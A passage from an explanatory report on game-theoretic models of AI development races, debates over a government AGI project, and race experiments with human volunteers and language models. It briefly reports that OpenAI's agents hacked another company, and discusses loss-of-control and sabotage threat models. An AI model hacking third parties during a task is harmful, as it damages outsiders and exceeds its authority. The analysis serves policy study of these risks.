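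Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Full information can also be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full information and 78% with private information.

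The paper describes complete ignorance as close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. CAISI and Epoch AI now publish regular comparisons of American and Chinese models, so full information is probably the more realistic case today, although companies keep some information secret.

The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A real developer can watch its rivals and slow down for only as long as they do.

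### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily, with each company responding to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, wrote the paper in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing.

Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm faces any danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While the more advanced firm is above it, both face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their future profits.

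A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at speed v, each firm's profit grows at rate v(α − β).

When both firms race, they always develop at full speed, whereas when they pace, they move along the threshold together at speed g. If one firm is ahead, it can wait at the threshold while the other catches up.

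The comparison between racing and pacing is simplest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Two firms that start level on the threshold can expect the following total profits, as multiples of their current profit, where r is the rate at which they discount the future:

- pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β));
- racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), because profits grow faster but a disaster may end them.

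Pacing is at least as good when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate cancels out. With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the threshold for λ is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% per unit of time.

A second, upper line is at (1 − g)α, or 15% with the same numbers. The two lines divide the possible hazards into three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

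| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is permanent pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | No | Yes |

If the unit of time is a year, firms facing a 4% hazard would race despite a roughly one in three chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

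The middle region exists because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both slow down, each gives up growth but also avoids harm from the other's growth, so it loses only α − β per unit of capability given up. When a firm slows down alone, its rival keeps growing and it loses the full α per unit. A firm that is level with a racing rival does not even reduce the danger by stopping, because the rival crosses the threshold anyway. A firm that is ahead can wait at the threshold, but only until the rival passes it.

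With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 times current profit and racing 5 times, but racing is still an equilibrium. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down first unless it expects the other to follow. This is the problem with David Sacks's suggestion that worried developers could slow down on their own.

Starting late can also make pacing impossible. With the same numbers, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain.

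Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two lines to 2% and 6%. But firms in the model cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it, so the model explains when they would give safety work more time, not how much they would invest in it.

### Hidden capabilities

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening that if either races, the other will race from then on. The threat is weaker if they can develop models in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees a model only when its owner deploys it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed during a delay of length D builds a lead of (1 − g)D before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

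The longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard. With the numbers used above, it is about four years at a 10% hazard, because racing is so dangerous that even a hidden lead is not worth much. At 6%, it is about eight months. Above the upper line, firms can sustain pacing with any delay. American companies already use their best models internally for months before selling them, so secrecy could matter at the lower hazard.

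Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and give METR, which tests AI models, as an example. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But an evaluator at OpenAI cannot reassure Beijing about a secret government programme, and no outside evaluator has comparable access to Chinese developers.

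Information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong's teams can respond to what they learn about each other only by cutting precautions, so knowing more is usually dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to check that the other is still pacing. Publishing capabilities is more likely to help if the rivals already have some arrangement to slow down, and may well do harm if they have none.

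### States that may share a disaster

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous new military technology. As in the Oxford model, a state can give up safety for better performance, and an accident may harm every state. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close have more reason to take risks. The overall effect of revealing capabilities therefore depends on how likely the states are to be close. Several of the 2026 estimates put China less than nine months behind the United States.

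Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, that is, when a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Officials who say that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world are describing a very decisive race.

The weaker side may still be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that when the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the weaker side is not very capable, the weaker side uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. It has less reason for restraint when it is capable and the rivals are highly adversarial.

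Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V to whoever does so first. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes damage D to both states. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the other state, −(1 − π)D.

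The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. The state prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I, however large the catastrophe would be.

If π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, a state prefers being first once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12. If the prize is worth 6, the first state expects to lose 3 and the second expects to lose 5, so both race even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". If the damage D doubles to 20, the region widens to between 2 and 22.

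Tan explains that nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not attack can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about zero and does not include the damage from a war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. That is why a state that waits in the example still suffers expected damage of 5. If the rival waited too, both would avoid the damage, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the damage from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the real race has already begun. That is a claim about what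 Washington and Beijing expect of each other, and neither model provides a way to test it. The agreement to hold a dialogue on AI suggests that each government thinks the other's behaviour might still change.

Fear of a less careful rival gives a state another reason to hurry. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Being first now also reduces the expected damage by D × 0.1. With D = 10, this reduction is worth 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Two states that each think themselves more careful would both hurry. Americans who argue that the most responsible developers must win the race are using this logic. If they are right about the difference in safety, it can be a good argument for one side, but it still makes the race faster.

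Tan proposes two remedies. One is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI, with the money put aside in advance. The penalty has to be twice the damage to bring about what a planner caring about both states would choose. Nobody could pay that in a global catastrophe, so the penalty is more practical for harm that people survive. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 45% of it, which would be a very large concession for a government that sees AI as a contest for dominance.

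Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take the prize. After the incidents of summer 2026, the heads of three frontier developers called for pacing AI development, and OpenAI asked for binding rules. These calls show that such incidents can at least change what competitors ask for, but they don't refute the prediction, because a developer can call for a slowdown without slowing down.

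### Why companies go too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the excess speed of competing American developers between two causes. The first is the contest for the commercial prize, which a developer has a better chance of winning if it arrives earlier. The second is uncounted hazard, which arises because a catastrophe would destroy what all the developers own, but each counts only its own loss.

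The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower takeoff lets developers learn more before models become very dangerous.

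A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. For N developers the minimum reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the chance of winning, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, it comes to 8.25%. An industry that chose one speed for everybody would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because no company could gain on another.

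| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| No uncounted hazard | 3.1% | 33% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, but the share that comes from ending the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Ending the contest first removes 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If developers first count all the hazard they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then removes the remaining 27 of the 69 points, or 39%. Neither share is the true one, because the contest and the hazard developers leave out multiply each other's effects. The average of the two shares is 65%.

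The shares also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the race carries a 25% risk, the contest's share is 69% in the first order and 20% in the second, averaging 44%. Uncounted hazard then accounts for slightly more than half.

These numbers belong to a scenario and are not estimates of how real companies behave. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing developers spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the contest accounts for whatever the other parts of the model do not explain. If full speed carries a risk below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that half share. Surveys of AI researchers give typical risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although they did not ask specifically about development at full speed.

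The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one developer adopts the common rule alone, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. A rule that raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% would lower the risk only to 54%, because developers would respond to the safer conditions by putting all their remaining computing power into capabilities. If they also kept to a common speed, the risk would be 4%.

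Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it covers safety controls but leaves each company free to choose its speed. Better audits could still make the race less dangerous, but the model does not measure how well audits work.

In Gan's model, more developers also make the race faster. The risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power, whereas in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, more competition shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

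Gan's model leaves out foreign developers, which seriously limits its use for the question of China. In the model, a common rule for American companies works because nobody outside the rule can win the prize. If Chinese developers could win it, American companies and officials would have a reason to reject the rule, and a stronger one the closer China was. The model does show that three American companies could race dangerously without any Chinese competitor.

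### How competition can raise safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that competition can also lead companies to invest more in safety. In its formal model, one provider sells access to an AI model, and several firms build it into their own products. The firms might be travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

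A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors. The industry as a whole gains less, because some of those sales would have gone to another firm. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The wish to take business from rivals makes firms safer in this model, whereas in Gan's it makes developers go faster.

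Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the firms' products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Under Tsoy's formulas, two competing firms then train their models with about 15% more safety data than the amount that would maximise industry profit. Five firms exceed that amount by about 53%.

However, more competitors do not always make products safer, because competition also reduces profits and sales, so each firm has less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, each firm uses about 17% less safety data when there are five firms than when there are two. The five firms are further above the level that would maximize industry profit than the two are, but that level is lower with five firms.

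The result also applies mostly to companies that use AI models rather than to frontier developers. The provider is the closest equivalent to a frontier developer, and it may invest too little because it has to bargain over access fees and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the other firms. The provider has no competitors in the main model. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training costs money but causes no delay. Under these conditions, a minimum safety standard can raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

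### What decides whether competition reduces safety

The models' results differ mostly because of their assumptions about who suffers from an accident, whether safety slows development, and how much being first is worth.

Competition can reward care when the company that causes an accident bears the damage, but each competitor has too little reason to be careful when an accident harms everyone. Many real harms fit neither case because they fall on outsiders. When OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, the direct victim was neither OpenAI's customer nor one of its main competitors. OpenAI had a reason to prevent the hack only to the extent that it expected to lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke regulation. Liability law can therefore change how competition affects safety.

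Safety work that makes a model more reliable also helps to sell it, while longer testing mainly delays its release. A frontier developer could therefore respond to competition by spending more on reliability and less on studying whether a future model might escape human control, and this shift would not be visible in its total safety budget.

The value of being first is the hardest assumption to check. Jason Furman doubts that the AI race has a winner, while Sytsma's simulations include cases where an early lead becomes permanent. In Gan's calculations, halving the benefit of arriving early makes developers slow down and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

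Competitors act on what they believe the prize is, and laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to such beliefs as the models predict. The formulas apply to both companies and governments because none depends on who owns the competitor. A state project that believed China would win everything if it arrived first would have as much reason to hurry as a private company with the same belief, unless public ownership also gave it a larger lead, fewer domestic rivals or more concern for the people a disaster would harm.

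## The case for a government project and the case for private companies

If the federal government merged the frontier developers into one project, they would stop racing each other. AI could still become more dangerous if the project put speed first, or if China responded with a project of its own. Economists have modelled how the number of developers affects safety, but predictions of how China would respond rest mostly on argument.

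### How the number of developers affects safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

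If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why a company might want binding rules out of self-interest.

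A simple example, whose assumptions and numbers are not from the paper, shows how such results can arise. Each of N equal firms spends a share a of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability a. The first firm to build AGI wins a prize worth 1 if the AGI is safe, but every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe.

1. For each unit of resources, a firm's own work is worth a(1 − a) − a², or a − 2a².
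2. A little more speed therefore adds value at the rate 1 − 4a.
3. Finishing also ends the race, so the firm gives up u, the value to it of a race that is still going on.
4. The firm has no reason to change its choice when 1 − 4a = u. The less the race is worth, the more the firm spends on speed.

With three firms, u is zero and a is 25%. When AGI arrives, each firm has a one in four chance of winning the prize and the same chance of losing an equal amount in a catastrophe. The table assumes that a firm spending everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI, and that firms discount the future at 5% a year.

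| Firms | Expected value to each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.59 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | +0.15 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.13 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | −0.23 | 30% | 31% |

Extra resources bring AGI sooner. With one or two firms, the earlier arrival makes the race more valuable, and each firm protects that value by devoting a larger share of its resources to safety. With more than three firms, the earlier arrival brings an expected loss closer, and a firm can improve its position only by winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but reduce danger below a critical number of firms and increase it above that number.

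In the example, merging five firms into one that has all their resources lowers the chance of catastrophe from 27% to 14%. Dziuda recommends something similar, limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. American policy has mostly supported companies, by helping them get land and electricity, without limiting their number. Nobody has measured the critical number, but if the United States is already above it, that support makes AGI more dangerous as well as bringing it sooner.

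In Gan's model, if each new developer adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, developers may devote less of their computing power to capabilities as their number rises. The overall risk still grows in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

### A cautious public competitor

A government could also run its own AGI project and let private companies continue theirs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, can encourage private competitors to be more careful.

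In the example, a public project with ten times the resources of one firm enters a race against five private firms and spends only 5% of its resources on speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 27% to 21%, almost entirely because the careful project sometimes wins. The private firms hardly change what they do. If there are only two private firms, they spend slightly more on speed because the project reduces their chance of winning. The overall risk still falls, from 23% to 15%. AGI arrives sooner in both cases because another competitor is working on it.

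The response of private companies is therefore uncertain. Similarly, in Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what a company is worth without it. With three developers, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and below that the rivals speed up.

A public project would also need a real chance of winning before private companies took much notice of it. The Harris School mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing public AI, but Apertus, the open model Swiss public institutions released in 2025, is far behind the best American models.

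### Adding China to the model

The most important omission is a foreign rival. Mergers, resource limits and government entry into the market are policies for firms under one government's authority, and the US government cannot merge or restrain Chinese developers.

Treating China as one more firm in the example gives a rough estimate of this effect. Five American firms and one Chinese firm of equal size produce a 28% chance of catastrophe. Merging the American firms lowers it to 19%. If China responds with a project as large as the American one, the chance rises to 21%, and the two projects together work towards AGI about a quarter faster than the six firms did.

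The assumptions behind this calculation favour the merger. It assumes that two governments are no more hostile to each other than two companies, although greater enmity makes a race less safe in the Oxford model. It leaves out sabotage and war. It also assumes that the merged project would care about safety as much as a company would, which the China commission's proposal for a national programme did not require.

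### Arguments for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the country needed a government-led AGI programme, and that the US government would commit fully to one. He expected companies to join through something like defence contracts, so the government would not have to seize them.

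Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But he did not think nationalisation was "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism, and the government had not started such a programme by December.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on security. A lead over China is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the model, and he doubted that start-ups could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A government project could require security clearances and guard its data centres. It also would not have to sell access to its models. If it didn't, Chinese developers would have no outputs to distil, but the project would lose the revenue that helps to pay for development.

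The government can require private companies to adopt much of this protection. A single project would also be a more valuable target, because one successful spy could take everything. Army security did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

The argument for a government project with the most support from formal models is that it would end the domestic race. But a government can also slow the companies down without owning them, through a common rule like Gan's. Gan finds that complete and immediate publication would work as well, because no company could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. However, published findings would also reach China, so this remedy conflicts with the argument about secrecy. A common rule avoids that conflict, but a government has to enforce it.

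Other supporters of public ownership care mainly about who controls AI. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asks who will own and benefit from a technology that could transform the economy and democracy. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict huge job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the founders of both companies feared what corporations would do with AI, and then built corporations that protect investors.

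Segal warns against government overreach, but he also supplies some of the best evidence for this concern. He notes that large AI companies could set technical standards that limit what governments can regulate, or cut weaker countries off from models and data during a dispute. The companies also understand their models better than the officials who are supposed to supervise them.

Some critics share the aims of government ownership but reject it as the remedy. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing who owns it would not alter this. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders agree with the senator that concentrated power is the most urgent danger, but reject his plan for the government to take half the stock in AI companies. They prefer AI that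 public bodies build themselves, which is close to the public competitor in the economic model.

The argument from security also conflicts with the argument from democratic control. A project secret enough to keep out Chinese spies would be hidden from most voters and members of Congress too, as the Manhattan Project was. A government project would probably answer to the president and a few officials, so the public would control it only in a narrow sense.

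### Arguments for private companies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work. In a nationalised industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes or profit-sharing. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

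Thierer's argument is strongest against a project that replaces all private developers and weaker against a small shareholding that leaves managers in charge, as the government's Intel stake largely does. Supporters of a project can reply that a few companies already control frontier AI, and that pooling their computing power would allow larger experiments. Whether larger experiments would make up for fewer independent attempts depends on how much progress still needs new ideas.

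Segal also argues that foreign partners may stop trusting American AI and adopt it more slowly if Washington oversteps or politicises its relationship with the companies. His example is the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, a private company, so private ownership does not prevent the problem. But partners would have more reason to worry if the American government owned the model they depended on.

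The prediction that a government project would be slow can be used to argue for or against it. If a bureaucratic project took several more years to build AGI, it would disappoint anyone trying to beat China. But people who fear AI itself may see the delay as an advantage, because it would give safety researchers the time that Amodei wants from pacing.

Opponents of state ownership also fear that politicians would misuse it. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, argues that even a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with an interest in profits, and so lead to "cronyism". He thinks the opportunities for propaganda would "make George Orwell blush", according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks has warned conservatives that the rules they are considering could be used against them by the next Democratic administration, according to The Next Web (2026). Democrats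 have the same reason to be wary of giving such powers to a Republican president.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports both sides. Private ownership did not protect Anthropic from punishment, but it let the company keep its two restrictions. If the director of a federal laboratory refused a similar order, the president could replace them. A company's power to refuse is valuable if the order is dangerous, but it is a serious problem if the company is wrong.

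### Whether a project would provoke China

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two assumptions used to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

- **War between great powers.** If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, Beijing has reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by force if necessary.
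- **Loss of control.** Each side has less time to make sure that it can control what it builds.
- **Damage to democracy.** Whoever controlled a successful project would have more power than a democracy's courts and legislature could check.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published in AI Frontiers, applies the argument to the China commission's recommendation. It notes that the nuclear arms race led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that President Kennedy put the chance of that crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

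*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reaches a similar conclusion. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority. It predicts that they will instead sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centres. It calls the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". For this deterrence to work, each side must notice the other's attempt in time, which is doubtful if the decisive progress comes from better algorithms rather than a huge new data centre.

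These arguments count more against a race to superintelligence than against government ownership. If Beijing thought OpenAI or Google was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, it would have the same reason to attack a private data centre. A declared national project might alarm Beijing more, because the government would have stated an intention that companies can deny. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want a large role for the government, including tighter control of advanced chips and better protection of models against theft.

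In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman propose replacing the race with an agreement not to build superintelligence. They argue that the agreement would be enforceable because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. The present industry does not fit this description well, because companies develop their most capable models in the same data centres that serve paying customers. A separate government project would fit it better, and inspectors might find it easier to monitor than five competing companies.

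Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The dialogue that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026 makes a treaty somewhat more likely than when he wrote.

### The effects of a single Western project

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines what would change if one project, probably with heavy American government involvement, replaced several. The direction of some of the effects is uncertain.

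| Question | How one project could help | How it could do harm or fail to help |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Rivals become colleagues | Few people dispute the benefit |
| American speed | Pools money, staff and computing power | Adds bureaucracy and removes competition |
| Race with China | A wider lead leaves more time for safety | China speeds up and cancels the lead |
| Protection of secrets | Fewer places to attack | A larger prize for a thief |
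| Concentration of power | Oversight has only one target | No competitor can limit what the project does |

A single project's effect on the race with China is especially hard to predict because it is unclear whether the project would make the United States faster and, if it did, how each country would respond. A longer lead may let Americans relax, or the announcement may convince Beijing that it has to commit all the resources it can to AI. Someone could therefore agree with Aschenbrenner that a lead is valuable and still oppose the project meant to produce it.

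In a rough research note published by Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Instead of trying to bring about a single project, they recommend working on measures that help with either one project or several, such as better governance.

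### Where the two sides disagree

Aschenbrenner, Thierer and Segal all want the United States to stay ahead, so fear of China alone cannot explain why they disagree about the government's role. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government must take charge, Thierer that it must not own any part of the industry, and Segal that it should build a stable partnership with private companies.

The two sides disagree first about who innovates faster. The evidence favours companies for now, because they built the current models and have most of the money. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. But this mostly shows what companies have done while the government was not trying. A government project that hired the same engineers and paid for the same computers would start where the companies are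 now, and its speed after that would depend on how officials managed it.

The two sides also disagree about who protects secrets better. Companies have lost large amounts of model output to distillation, and governments have lost weapon designs to spies. These failures are hard to compare because companies sell access to their models, while weapons laboratories do not sell access to their designs. Someone who thinks companies innovate faster but governments guard secrets better has good reason to prefer strict security rules for private developers, a form of soft nationalisation.

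How Beijing would respond to an American government project is the most important question in this debate and the one with the least evidence. Aschenbrenner expects China to race whatever the United States does, so he thinks the United States would gain nothing by holding back. Katzke and Futerman expect China to react to what Americans build, so an American project could cause the race it was meant to win. By 2025 China had not pooled its computing power for a national AGI project, although American companies were spending heavily and American officials talked constantly of winning. This is weak evidence that private competition has not provoked the strongest possible response, but nobody has seen how Beijing would react to a declared American government project.

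## Experiments and simulation games

Because researchers cannot experiment on governments, they can instead pay volunteers to race each other or ask people to play presidents and company heads in a simulated crisis. Paid races can test whether people take fewer precautions under the conditions described in formal race models. Simulated crises can reveal what informed people expect governments to do, including whether they would take control of AI companies.

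### Volunteers in a paid race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Each participant played a company racing one other participant's company for "technological supremacy". The rules were:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
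2. Players earn points every round. Two Safe players get 1 point each and two Unsafe players get 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average is nine rounds.
4. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
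5. The winner, or each tied player, may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives the player's expected points.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
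| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

The rules reward a narrow win, because a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays Safe and carries only a 10% risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. The maximum therefore matters much less to a player who wants to stay just ahead than to one who always chooses Unsafe. When the maximum is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe.

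Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the average rates from the second round on were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

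The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions. Participants apparently did respond to risk when the difference was large. This is weaker evidence than a preregistered result because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing how people behaved.

### Rivals' choices and falling behind

The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For a player who was about level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, that would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

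In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, the coefficient was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs. The researchers warn against treating the association as the causal effect of a rival's last move.

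The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). Another version, which omitted the player's first-round choice, gave a similar but non-significant estimate (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the association was small, and it was reversed if the rival had chosen Safe. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

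The rules may also explain some of the effect. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up. A real developer can cause an accident from second place. A setback in this experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas in the Oxford model, and in most of the others that deal with catastrophe, an accident harms the rival too.

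The experiment's most important limitation for American policy is that every participant was in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the risk but never removed the rival, so their results show at most how people behave once they are racing, not whether people without a rival would have been more careful.

The participants also played for a bonus of at most £5, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. Han's funding included a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, but nothing in the null results on both registered hypotheses suggests that the grant influenced what the researchers reported.

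### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a larger team that had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
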